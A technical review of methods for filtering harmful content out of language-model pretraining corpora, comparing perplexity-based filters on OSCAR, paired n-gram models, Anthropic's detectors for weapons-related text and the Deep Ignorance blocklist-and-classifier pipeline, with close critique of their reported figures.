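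Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, measured how such a filter affects harmful pages. They took 5.8 million pages from a late 2020 crawl, split them into thirds by perplexity under a Wikipedia model, and ran several detectors on each third. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Detector | All pages flagged | Third closest to Wikipedia | Third farthest from Wikipedia | Flagged pages lost by dropping the farthest third |
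|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% | 90% |
| Three or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% | 76% |
| Three or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% | 43% |
| HateSonar, a simple classifier | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% | 42% |
| DELIMIT, a BERT classifier | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% | 36% |

The filter removes a third of the corpus to get these results, and dropping a random third would remove 33% of any kind of page. The Wikipedia model therefore does well on pornography but little better than chance on hate speech. The hate detectors make many mistakes, so the exact percentages mean little, but all three show the same pattern.

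Jansen and colleagues, at the University of Mannheim, tried the reverse, a model of harmful pages, after two attempts with trained classifiers had failed.

### Labels from a list of web addresses

The researchers wanted to clean OSCAR, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl. Some of its pages were already labelled "adult", but nobody had read them. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* that the label depends only on a page's address. It comes from UT1, a blocklist that schools use to control internet access, which has about 3.7 million adult entries.

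When Abadji's team checked 100 of the labelled French pages, 77 were pornographic. Two of the others came from LGBTQI+ sites, and most of the rest came from sites that did not belong on the list, perhaps because their addresses had once hosted pornography. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, includes labels from the same list but leaves removal to its users, mainly because of these false positives.

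The UT1 list also misses a lot, probably labelling well under a tenth of the pornography in OSCAR. It labelled 0.06% of the French pages. Annotators for *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) read about 200 pages per language from another cleaned web corpus and found that about 1% of the English pages were pornographic, and usually 0–2% in other languages. These figures are rough because the samples were small.

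In their web experiments, Jansen's team counted a page as harmful if it was on a site that UT1 lists as adult, although they had set out to find "adult and harmful" content. They included hate speech only in the tweets they used first.

### Two classifiers that flagged most of the web

For their first attempt, Jansen and colleagues combined two public Twitter datasets into 79,654 tweets, slightly more than half of them hate speech or cyberbullying. Their classifiers reached macro F1 scores between 85% and 92% on held-out tweets. They then ran two of them on a gigabyte of OSCAR. FastText, which had scored 89%, flagged 74.8% of the pages in 42 seconds. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that had scored 91%, flagged 78.7% in six and a half hours. The older methods produced no results because preparing the text for them was still unfinished after four days.

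UT1 had labelled 23 pages in that gigabyte. Even if the true number was fifty times higher, nearly all the flagged pages were harmless.

fastText flagged about three in four web pages, although its F1 of 89% on a balanced set of tweets suggests that it wrongly flagged only around one harmless tweet in ten. The difference must come from the text itself rather than the rarity of harm, because when almost every page is harmless, the flagged share is roughly the false-positive rate, which does not depend on prevalence. A hotel listing or a page of product reviews resembles neither an abusive tweet nor a harmless one, so a classifier trained only on tweets has no good basis for classifying it.

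The second attempt replaced the tweets with longer documents. The harmful examples were 3,292 English OSCAR pages with the adult label. The harmless examples were 3,420 documents from The Pile, a large English training corpus, using only the parts not drawn from a general web crawl, such as Wikipedia, YouTube subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. FastText scored 91% on held-out examples, then flagged 65.4% of the gigabyte.

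This second failure likely occurred because all the harmful examples came from a web crawl and none of the harmless ones did. Menus, cookie notices, prices and "click here" links would separate the two classes almost as well as sexual vocabulary. A classifier that learned only to tell crawled pages from curated documents would get a nearly perfect test score and then flag nearly all of OSCAR, since all of OSCAR is crawled. FastText's 65.4% suggests that it learned much of this distinction as well as some of the intended one. Jansen and colleagues do not raise this possibility. The obvious test would have been to use ordinary OSCAR pages as the harmless examples; a few unlabelled pornographic pages among them would have done little damage.

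### Perplexity under a model of adult pages

In the third attempt, Jansen and colleagues used KenLM to train an n-gram model on adult pages alone. Such a model counts the short runs of words in its training text and gives high probability to those that occur often. A smoothing rule reserves a little probability for runs absent from that text. The filter flags every page whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

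A trial model trained on 2,634 pages reached a best macro F1 of 78.4% on the validation set, at a threshold of 2,906. The researchers then trained a second model on about ten times as much text, 23,702 adult pages from the first 900 English files of OSCAR. Its best validation score was 99.97%, at a threshold of 13.51. They also tried two stricter thresholds.

| Threshold | Macro F1 on the test set | Share of the gigabyte flagged |
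|---|---|---|
| 4.22 | 94% | 0.49% |
| 5.31 | 98% | 0.79% |
| 13.51 | 99% | 1.01% |

Scoring the gigabyte took about 50 seconds, nearly as fast as fastText. The team estimated that scoring all 3.2 terabytes of OSCAR's English text would take 44 hours on their modest hardware.

They preferred this method mainly because 1.01% is a more realistic amount of harmful content than 65%. The 1.01% figure is close to the 1% that the HPLT annotators found and to the 0.7–2.4% of pages on which Luccioni and Viviano found sexual terms, but a filter that flagged 1% of pages at random would match these figures equally well. The flagged share also depends on the threshold, and the researchers do not report raising fastText's threshold until it also flagged 1% of pages. A proper comparison would set each method to flag the same number of pages and have people read them.

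The 99% is also less impressive than it looks, because the test set's harmless documents again came from The Pile. The same confound applies, though it is milder because the language model saw only one of the two sources in training and could not learn to contrast them. Enron emails and encyclopedia articles are still bound to have high perplexity under a model trained on pornographic web pages. A harmless web shop would be harder to tell apart, because it shares some of those pages' layout and stock phrases, but the test set contained no web shops. The low flagged share on OSCAR does show, unlike the fastText results, that the model was not simply flagging everything from the web.

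The other reason is that the harmful test pages had the same UT1 labels as the training pages, and there is no sign that the researchers prevented pages from the same website from appearing in both sets. A model can do very well on such a test by recognising particular sites.

### Four pages out of 31

In a better test, Jansen and colleagues compared the model's flags with the existing adult labels in two further one-gigabyte files. One file had supplied some of the training pages, and the team had used the other for neither training nor testing.

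The published counts appear to have the false-positive and false-negative columns swapped. As printed, they imply that the first file contains 1,215 pages with the adult label, of which the model flagged 28. That conflicts with the earlier gigabyte, where only 23 pages had the label. It also conflicts with the accompanying text, which describes the "false negatives" as harmful pages that the model found and the labels had missed. If the columns are switched, the model flagged 1,215 of 119,325 pages, or 1.02%, close to the 1.01% reported before.

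| | File used for training | Fresh file |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 119,325 | 119,280 |
| Labelled adult and flagged | 28 | 4 |
| Labelled adult but not flagged | 0 | 27 |
| Flagged without the label | 1,187 | 1,225 |
| Recall on labelled pages | 100% | 13% |

The 28 out of 28 is unsurprising, because the model had been trained on pages from that file. On the fresh file it found 4 of 31 labelled pages. Given sampling error alone, the true recall could be anywhere from about 5% to 29%, and some of the 31 labels are probably wrong. If 77% of them are right, as in the French check, the model found at most 4 of about 24 pornographic pages, or 17%. This is better than chance, since flagging 1% of the file at random would have caught at most one labelled page, but it is far below what an F1 of 99% would lead a developer to expect.

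Jansen and colleagues treat the 1,225 flagged pages without a label as newly discovered harmful content. Some surely are, given how much UT1 misses, but nobody read them, and it is hard to believe that most are harmful. If all 1,229 flagged pages were harmful and made up 13% of the harmful pages in the file, the file would contain about 9,500 harmful pages, or 8% of all its pages. If instead 1–2% of the file is harmful, a model with 13% recall would have found 150 to 310 harmful pages, for a precision of 13% to 25%. The labelled pages may be unusually hard for the model to recognise, in which case precision would be higher. Reading a hundred of the flagged pages would have settled whether most are harmful.

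### Was the model matching near-copies?

A threshold of 13.51 is very low for an n-gram model. Moore and Lewis's best model of parliamentary speech, which is much more uniform than web text, had a perplexity of 101 on held-out proceedings. *Unsupervised Outlier Detection for Language-Independent Text Quality Filtering* (Daðason and Loftsson, 2024) plots Icelandic web documents on a perplexity scale that runs to 2,000. Perplexities from different models are not strictly comparable, because they depend on vocabulary and tokenization, but these gaps are very large.

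At the strictest threshold, 4.22, the F1 for the harmful class was still 95%. If no harmless document had a perplexity below 4.22, that F1 implies that about 90% of the harmful test pages did. An n-gram model can rarely predict text that well unless it has seen most of it before.

The low scores most plausibly came from near-copies of training pages, such as other pages from the same site with the same menus, tag lists and legal notices. This is an inference, as Jansen and colleagues do not discuss duplicates, but the corpus would have contained many. Abadji and colleagues left duplicates in most of OSCAR 22.01, partly because removing repeated lines would have broken up the documents, and produced a deduplicated version only for English. Wenzek and colleagues found that duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a crawl snapshot. Near-copies would also explain why the best threshold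 fell so steeply once the training set was large enough to include several pages from many sites.

The model missed 27 of the 31 pornographic pages in the fresh file. If such pages used the same few phrases everywhere, the model should have detected them there too.

Jansen and colleagues explain the misses differently. They collected the training pages in order from the first 900 files, so the model may have learned only the kinds of adult content found there. They suggest training on all the labelled pages in each language. This could help under either explanation, because a larger training set would cover more sites, but better results would not show that the model can recognise a site it has never seen. Matching near-copies is somewhat useful for finding more pages from known pornographic sites, but ordinary deduplication software can do much of that without a language model.

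### Why one model is not enough

With only one model, boilerplate can look more harmful than a harmful page. In an example with invented but reasonable scores, the harmful-text model gives a page containing only a cookie notice and a menu an average log-probability of −1.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), because its training data contains thousands of these from pornographic sites. A harmful page written in fresh prose averages −3.0.

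| | Harmful-text model | Perplexity | General model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | −1.5 | 4.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Harmful page | −3.0 | 20.1 | −3.1 | +0.1 |

At a threshold of 13.51, the filter removes the cookie notice and keeps the harmful page. Any threshold high enough to remove the harmful page also removes the notice. Subtracting the harmful-text model's score from a general model's score separates the two pages. The general model predicts the notice even better than the harmful-text model does, and the harmful page slightly worse, so the difference is negative for the notice and positive for the harmful page.

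The subtraction works only if the general model was trained on the same kind of boilerplate. If it had been trained only on Wikipedia, it might have given the cookie notice a score of −4.0. The difference would then be +2.5, and the cookie notice would look far more harmful than the harmful page. The fastText experiment had a similar confound. To avoid it, the comparison text has to come from the same kind of source as the harmful text.

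Losing boilerplate matters little, and many pipelines try to delete it anyway. Keeping a harmful page because it is well written or original is a more serious error.

### Use in later corpora

The OSCAR project soon adopted the single-model score. Its *Dataset Card for "OSCAR 23.01"* (2023) lists adult-content detection with KenLM among the release's new features. Each document has a perplexity score from a model of harmful text, and lower scores mean a higher probability of harmful or adult content, according to the project's *OSCAR Quickstart*. The guide includes a sample record with a score of 4,063 but no suggested threshold, so users have to find their own.

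*Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2024) describes a project to build open language models for the main European languages. Its developers ran OSCAR's software on 60 crawl snapshots containing 173 billion documents and deleted every page with a harmful-text perplexity below 5. In the example above, that threshold would still remove the boilerplate and keep the harmful page. All their filters together removed an average of 96.94% of documents in each language, presumably mostly because they were short or badly formatted. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for the harm filter or estimate its errors.

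The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes web data from 20 snapshots that went through the same software. It, too, gives no error rates for this score. The 4 out of 31 result seems to be the only published evidence on how well the method works on fresh web pages.

Smaller languages also have little labelled text to train on. Jansen and colleagues point out that the method does not depend on the language and could extend to 35 of OSCAR's languages, but OSCAR 22.01 has only 289 kilobytes of adult-labelled text in Catalan and 140 kilobytes in Basque, against 2.6 gigabytes in English. Even the trial English model, trained on 14 megabytes, reached only 78.4% on an easy validation set.

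### A good model and a bad model

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, paired two n-gram models. They trained the "good" model on 300,000 samples each of scientific papers and textbook-style material, and the "bad" model on a million tweets and 776,142 spam messages. They describe the bad model as the first KenLM trained on noisy, low-quality text, though the OSCAR model of adult pages came three years earlier.

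The two perplexities have different scales, so the researchers standardised each one, subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$. They then combined them with unequal weights:

$$P_{\text{pair}}(x) = 0.7\,\frac{P_{\text{good}}(x)-\mu_{\text{good}}}{\sigma_{\text{good}}} - 0.3\,\frac{P_{\text{bad}}(x)-\mu_{\text{bad}}}{\sigma_{\text{bad}}}.$$

A low result means that a page resembles the papers and textbooks more than the tweets and spam. The calculation is similar to a log-likelihood ratio, but it subtracts perplexities rather than their logarithms. Because the weights are unequal (0.7 and 0.3), the effect of a page being easy or hard for both models to predict only partly cancels out.

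Kim and colleagues scored 211 million web pages and kept the best 30% or 60%. They measured recall, the share of pages rated educational by another classifier that the filter kept. Keeping pages at random would give a recall of 30% or 60%, respectively.

| Filter | Recall, keeping 30% | Recall, keeping 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model | 55.3% | 85.1% |
| Bad model alone | 34.0% | 70.3% |
| Good model alone | 70.6% | 92.0% |
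| FastText, trained on the same good and bad data | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Good and bad models together | 81.9% | 96.5% |

The bad model alone was barely better than chance at the stricter cut, yet adding it to the good model raised recall by 11 percentage points. Pairing the good model with the Wikipedia model instead lowered recall to 63.1%, so the gain did not come simply from having two models. The bad model caught pages that the good model let through, such as a politely worded advertisement for online roulette. Scoring the 211 million pages with both models took 65 minutes instead of 37 on a 128-core machine, and cost $2.50 instead of $1.42.

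The pair also beat fastText when both were trained on the same data, in one of the few direct comparisons between a likelihood-based score and a trained classifier. The comparison slightly favours the pair because its weight of 0.7 was the best of those tried at the 30% cut, apparently on the same pages used for the final scores, and fastText was not tuned in a similar way.

These figures measure the recall of educational pages, not harm, so a filter could score well while keeping a hateful essay in academic prose. When the researchers added hate speech and profanity to the bad model's training data, average recall over the two cuts fell from 89.2% to 87.2%, so they left those datasets out. They think the toxic examples were too concentrated and extreme to resemble ordinary web text, whereas tweets and spam were closer to it. Leaving out the toxic data was reasonable for a filter meant to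 keep educational pages, but someone building a harm filter would need to know how many hateful pages each version removed, which the experiment did not count.

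## Six detectors for weapons-related text compared: Anthropic, 2025

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested both families of detector on the same documents, which few others have done. They wanted to remove pages that teach a model about CBRN weapons and measure how much less the model then knew. They first compared the detectors on a labelled test set, then ran the most practical one over a real pretraining corpus and trained models on what was left. They used the likelihood-based detector only on the test set.

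### The detectors

Two of the six detectors were prompted classifiers. For each, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model from 2024, a "constitution" (a written policy on CBRN content) and had it flag any text that broke the policy. The two constitutions covered different aspects of CBRN.

The fine-tuned classifier was a small language model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. The method comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained those on synthetic data, so this classifier's training data may not have included any labelled web pages.

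FastText was trained on labelled examples too, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The simplest detector searched each document for a list of CBRN-related names and scored how densely they occurred. It misses a page that uses a name not on the list, and it probably gives a high score to a news report that repeats a listed name.

The likelihood-based detector, holdout loss, compares a "canary" model specialised in harmful CBRN text with a base model. It flags a document if the canary's perplexity is much lower than the base model's. The score is the log-likelihood ratio per token, computed with large neural networks instead of n-gram models. If the base model has a perplexity of 12 on a page and the canary has 8, the score is log(12/8), or about 0.41 nats per token.

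Chen and colleagues built the canary in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned a base model on harmful documents, with the usual objective of predicting the next token. In the second, they put harmful documents in the prompt of a "helpful-only" model (one that hasn't been trained to refuse requests), without changing its weights, and measured how well it predicted the document that followed. Prompting is quicker to set up, but any document becomes easier to predict after several others in the same format. Harmless examples in the base model's prompt would cancel some of that effect, though Chen and colleagues don't mention using any.

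| Detector | Underlying model | Relative cost per page | F1 on the synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | High | 0.96 |
| Prompted classifier, second version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | High | 0.94 or lower |
| Holdout loss, both versions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | High, with two models to run | 0.94 or lower |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet's smaller sibling | Moderate | 0.94 |
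| FastText | Word and word-pair vectors | Orders of magnitude below the fine-tuned classifier | 0.94 or lower |
| Named entities | None | Lowest | Not tested |

Chen and colleagues give exact scores for only the two best detectors, so the "0.94 or lower" entries are inferred from the ranking. They left out the named-entity list because it was meant to catch only part of the harm.

### Where holdout loss comes from

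Chen and colleagues credit the method to Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, who were not trying to detect harm. (Mrinank Sharma is an author of both papers.) They wanted to speed up training by skipping examples that teach a model nothing. At each step their method draws a large batch and computes two losses for every example $x$ with label $y$. One is the loss under the model in training, and the other is the loss under a small model trained beforehand on held-out data. The method then trains only on the examples with the largest difference:

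$$L[y \mid x;\ \text{data seen so far}] - L[y \mid x;\ \text{held-out data}].$$

If the model has already learned an example, the first loss is low. If an example is mislabelled, the second loss is high, because held-out data doesn't help predict a wrong label. High scores therefore go to examples that the model can learn but hasn't yet. On a set of over a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabelled, this method needed 18 times fewer steps than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

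Chen and colleagues kept Mindermann's subtraction but changed almost everything else. Mindermann's held-out data came from the same source as the training data, while the canary's documents are deliberately unlike most of the corpus. A fixed base model replaces the model in training, and the loss covers the whole document instead of a label. A high score now means that a page resembles the harmful documents, not that it is worth learning. The method is much closer to Moore and Lewis's 2010 method than to Mindermann's, and it uses no held-out data despite its name.

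The extra computation was an issue even for the original purpose. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a study of methods for faster training, lists three overheads: training the small model, running it once over the whole training set, and computing extra losses to choose each batch. A harm filter avoids the third but must run two models over every page.

*CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same score to select useful text, and reports how much compute this takes. Training on a token takes about as much compute as three forward passes (a forward pass is what a model does to score a text), so scoring with two models as large as the one being trained would add two thirds to the training compute. *CoLoR-Filter* used scoring models with 150 million parameters to choose data for a model with 1.2 billion, whose forward pass takes about 5.5 times as much compute. At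 that ratio, scoring every page once adds only 12%. Holdout loss took too much compute to run on a whole corpus because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the method doesn't require such a large model.

### A test set written by language models

No labelled documents were available, so Chen and colleagues had language models write them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. A helpful-only version of Sonnet wrote the harmful ones by answering CBRN questions from WMDP, a benchmark that tests for knowledge useful in building weapons.

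On this test, holdout loss used Sonnet but did no better than a much smaller model trained on labeled data. This is only weak evidence against holdout loss, because the test does not closely resemble the web.

Every document in the test set is a model's answer to an exam question. The set therefore leaves out harmless pages on related topics, such as news stories, histories of arms control and safety regulations, which cause many false positives. It also leaves out long pages with one harmful paragraph. The harmless half covers only chemistry and biology, so a detector could flag every page about nuclear physics without lowering its score.

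Besides harmfulness, the two classes also differ in which benchmarks their questions came from and which version of Sonnet wrote the answers. A detector could therefore get part of its score by recognising the style of WMDP answers, much as the OSCAR classifiers probably learned to tell crawled pages from curated ones.

The ranking is harder to interpret because Sonnet was both writer and judge, and its own explanations may have been unusually easy for it to classify. The effect of Sonnet's authorship on holdout loss is less clear. Language models usually predict their own writing well, and if the base model already has a perplexity of 2 on a document, the canary can gain at most 0.69 nats per token, compared with 2.3 at a perplexity of 10. Harmful documents might therefore stand out less in this test than on the web.

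Chen and colleagues don't report how many documents they used or what share were harmful. If half were harmful and the prompted classifier's precision and recall were both 0.96, it would have flagged 4% of the harmless documents. In a corpus where 0.1% of pages are harmful, its precision would then be about 2%, and the fine-tuned classifier's would be 1.5%. On this evidence, neither detector is accurate enough to find weapons-related pages without also removing many harmless ones. The 0.02 gap between the two detectors could be chance if the test had only a few hundred documents.

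### The pretraining runs

Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They built the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

They measured harmful knowledge with WMDP, and useful abilities with tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge. They also tracked MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately, because an overly broad filter would damage those first. For multiple-choice tests, they compared how far each model scored above guessing:

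$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{filtered}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{chance}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{unfiltered}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{chance}}}.$$

A relative score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model was only guessing.

At the chosen threshold, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. None of the useful abilities fell significantly. The mathematics results were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

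The effect is very probably real. Each accuracy has an error of ±0.4 points, and if those are standard errors, the drop of 2.9 points is about five times its standard error. The size of the reduction is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 22% to 44%. The researchers also picked this threshold from several after seeing the results, which tends to make the chosen threshold look better than it is.

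The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the result may not carry over to a model with enough knowledge to be dangerous. Two thirds of that margin remained after filtering. The classifier may have missed many relevant pages, or some WMDP questions may be answerable from ordinary science. The published results can't separate these explanations because they include neither an estimate of recall nor the share of the corpus removed. Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged documents and found that these matched the content the filter was meant to remove. This is some evidence of good precision, but they give no count, and reading flagged pages can't show what the filter missed.

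Anthropic has since looked for alternatives to filtering. Its article *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wants one model with advanced virology and one without has to train both. The article describes an experimental method that confines each kind of dual-use knowledge to a part of the model that developers can delete. Developers would still need to detect which training text belongs in which part.

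### Why the best detector on the test made the filter worse

Chen and colleagues could not run Sonnet on the whole corpus, but they could use it as a second step after the fine-tuned classifier. They compared three filters over a range of thresholds: the fine-tuned classifier alone, the fine-tuned classifier in parallel with the named-entity list, and the fine-tuned classifier followed by the prompted Sonnet classifier.

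The named-entity list made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most pages containing those names. The prompted classifier, the best detector on the synthetic test, removed the benefit altogether. Models trained on the two-step filter's output did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

The slight improvement is probably noise. With errors of 0.4 points on both accuracies, a relative score near 1 has a standard error of about 0.065, so a score of 1.05 would not be evidence of a real increase. The loss of the benefit still needs an explanation.

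Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones used in the test, and that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. Both suggestions are plausible, but the first is incomplete because the fine-tuned classifier was also applied to real pages after the synthetic test. If its training examples were synthetic too, it had no obvious advantage on real pages.

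The way the filters combine may explain more. A two-step filter normally removes a page only if both steps flag it, so the second step can improve precision but not recall. If the two detectors had recalls of 94% and 96% and made independent errors, the combination would catch 90% of harmful pages. But if Sonnet agreed with only a tenth of the fine-tuned classifier's correct flags on real pages, nine tenths of those pages would stay in the corpus, even if the first step's threshold were lowered.

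Missed harmful documents are likely to raise a model's WMDP score, because a few of them can teach it a subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that even low-quality classifiers can be highly effective if developers lower the threshold to gain recall and accept less precision, provided the training run is large enough. A cautious second check raises precision but reduces recall.

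Sonnet may also have been right about the pages. WMDP tests knowledge related to weapons, and a model can learn much of it from legitimate research papers. A large model that follows its constitution closely might clear such a paper because it breaks no rule, while the small classifier, relying more on subject and vocabulary, might flag it. Sonnet would then apply the written policy more accurately but still be the worse filter as measured by WMDP. In that case, the policy, rather than the prompting, would need to change to cover whatever teaches the unwanted knowledge.

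Labeling a few hundred of the pages that the fine-tuned classifier flagged and Sonnet cleared would help decide between these explanations. If most violated the constitution, Sonnet was applying it badly, but if most were ordinary science, the constitution and the benchmark were measuring different things. Chen and colleagues don't report such a check. They also didn't run the prompted classifier on its own, so the experiment shows that it worked badly as a second step but gives little evidence about whether it was a bad detector. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and current ones may follow a written policy better.

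### Holdout loss on web pages

None of the three filters used holdout loss, so its false positives and misses on web data are unknown. The best available evidence comes from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who ran the fine-tuned version of the score over C4, which has about 175 billion tokens.

They trained a base model on 3.1 billion tokens of C4, then fine-tuned a copy on 25 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright works. They then looked for web pages that the copy predicted relatively well. Fiction and dialogue scored highly, as intended. The highest scores also went to poetry, tables of contents and text in archaic English, including a passage on when to fish for trout. Garbled characters and advertisements scored lowest. The score reflected spelling, period and layout as well as subject.

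A CBRN canary would presumably also learn whatever its harmful documents have in common. Chen and colleagues don't say where those documents came from, but given the lack of labelled data, a language model may well have written them. If so, the canary would learn the style of a chatbot explaining science, and might flag tidy explanatory pages on harmless topics. The remedy, as with the OSCAR model, is matched comparison text. Here that means fine-tuning the base model too, on harmless documents of the same format and origin.

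Subtracting the base model's score improved data selection in a second experiment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues selected C4 pages that resembled the training questions of eight question-answering benchmarks, then trained 150-million-parameter models on them. Selecting pages by the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' scores gave an average accuracy of 49.1%. Selecting by the fine-tuned model's score alone gave 46.0%, no better than the 46.3% from random pages.

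The threshold is a harder problem. Fine-tuning on books made the model worse at predicting nearly everything else. On a typical C4 page, its loss was 0.73 nats per token higher than the base model's, which roughly doubles the perplexity. Even on a page of fictional dialogue from the best 3%, its loss was 0.40 higher. Chen and colleagues describe a rule that flags a page only when the specialised model has the lower perplexity. Such a rule would have missed that page and almost everything else that was book-like. Fine-tuning might worsen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions less than those of a model with 150 million parameters. But a threshold that works on synthetic answers could still flag far too few or far too many web pages, so a developer would have to set it again on pages from the corpus.

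No later study seems to have used a difference in loss to remove harmful pages from a web-scale corpus. The main published experiments on removing dangerous knowledge, or medical text as a stand-in for it, have used trained classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies one to pages selected by a blocklist, and both *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and *DETER* train their own. Compute is no longer a good reason to avoid the loss-based method, since two 150-million-parameter models were enough to score C4. It is harder to find realistic harmful documents to train the canary on, and people with the expertise to read what it flags.

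## A blocklist followed by a classifier for dual-use biology: Deep Ignorance, 2025

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, focuses on open-weight models. Anyone can download and retrain these models, so safeguards added after pretraining are easy to remove. The researchers ran a word list over every document and a classifier only over the documents that the list flagged, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered data. Anthropic's two-step filter instead sent pages from a small classifier to a large one, and the second step undid the benefit.

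Deep Ignorance filters out what it calls biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to harmful knowledge. The definition comes from WMDP, the benchmark that Anthropic also used. Its makers had collected 24,453 research papers containing such knowledge, including the sources of the benchmark's biology questions. The filter counts a document as harmful, roughly, if it resembles those papers.

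### Building the two stages

The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, extract specialised terms from 15,231 of the papers. In a second pass, the model checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept only the 6,178 terms for which the harmful papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences in the labelled biology papers. A document with two or more of these terms goes to the classifier, and other documents stay in the corpus without further review.

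The main training phase used 500 billion tokens of English web pages, and the "annealing" phase that followed used 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and question-and-answer text. The blocklist let through 91.58% of the 410 million web documents in the main phase and 90.64% of the annealing documents.

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a newer relative of BERT that can take in 8,192 tokens at once. The researchers fine-tuned it on 198,184 documents.

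| Source of training documents | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled documents from the makers of WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |

The last row addresses the problem that probably made the OSCAR classifiers fail, since both classes here include ordinary web pages. The researchers drew these pages from those the blocklist had flagged, which are the only pages the classifier has to judge.

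The classifier splits a long document into chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. This threshold is so low that, if the scores were accurate probabilities, the filter would remove a document with a 98% chance of being harmless. The researchers chose to over-filter because they worried more about missing harmful documents than about removing harmless ones.

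### What the order saves

Building and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About half of that went to generating the synthetic lectures, exams and articles. Running the classifier took only about 0.25% of the training computation, because it processed fewer than one document in ten. If it had processed every document, it would have taken up to 2.9%, and the total would have been up to 3.5%. These are upper estimates because long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, and so reach the classifier, and they also take more computation to classify.

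Filtering looks more demanding when measured in hardware time. It took about a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 used to train one model. The share is this high presumably because the processors spent much of the time waiting or running well below capacity. A developer can reuse the filtered corpus for several models, though, and filtering does not take longer for a larger model.

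### Why the list limits recall

The classifier can't flag a document that it never receives. If the list flags a share $r_1$ of the harmful documents and the classifier flags a share $r_2$ of those, then

$$\text{recall} = r_1 \times r_2.$$

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 harmful documents. A blocklist that catches 95% of them passes 9,500 to the classifier. If the classifier flags 90% of those, the filter removes 8,550, and recall is 85.5%. Lowering the classifier's threshold could recover some of the 950 it missed, but not the 500 the blocklist missed, so recall can't exceed 95% even with a perfect classifier.

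False-positive rates multiply in the same way, which is the reason to have a second stage. If the list wrongly flags 8% of the harmless documents, only 11% of the documents it flags are harmful. If the classifier then wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless documents it receives, precision rises to 52%. The first stage should therefore have very high recall, even if its precision is poor. A developer could raise its recall by passing on documents that contain only one listed term, but the classifier would then have more documents to process.

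### How well each stage performs

*Deep Ignorance* gives precision and recall for the list on two test sets.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP documents and rewritten papers | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by Llama | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The researchers conclude that the filter probably removes the vast majority of harmful documents, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. They drew all the Llama-labelled pages from pages the list had already flagged, so the list was bound to catch every harmful page among them. Adding those 1,027 automatic successes to the first test gives exactly the 98.21% in the second row, so that figure does not measure the list's recall on web pages.

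The 98.02% was measured on easy material. The harmful documents in that test were papers of the same kind as those that supplied the blocklist's terms, and rewritten versions of those papers. The prompts for the lectures and articles required the model to keep all the technical terminology, so these rewrites don't test whether the blocklist would catch a plain-language explanation.

Precision on the web is probably much lower than 44%, since over a third of the documents in the larger test set were harmful. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web pages and judged 11% of them harmful. If those pages were a random sample, the list was wrong about nearly nine in ten of the web pages it flagged, and the harmful pages it caught made up about 1% of the corpus. The true share may be smaller, because the prompt told Llama to count borderline pages as harmful.

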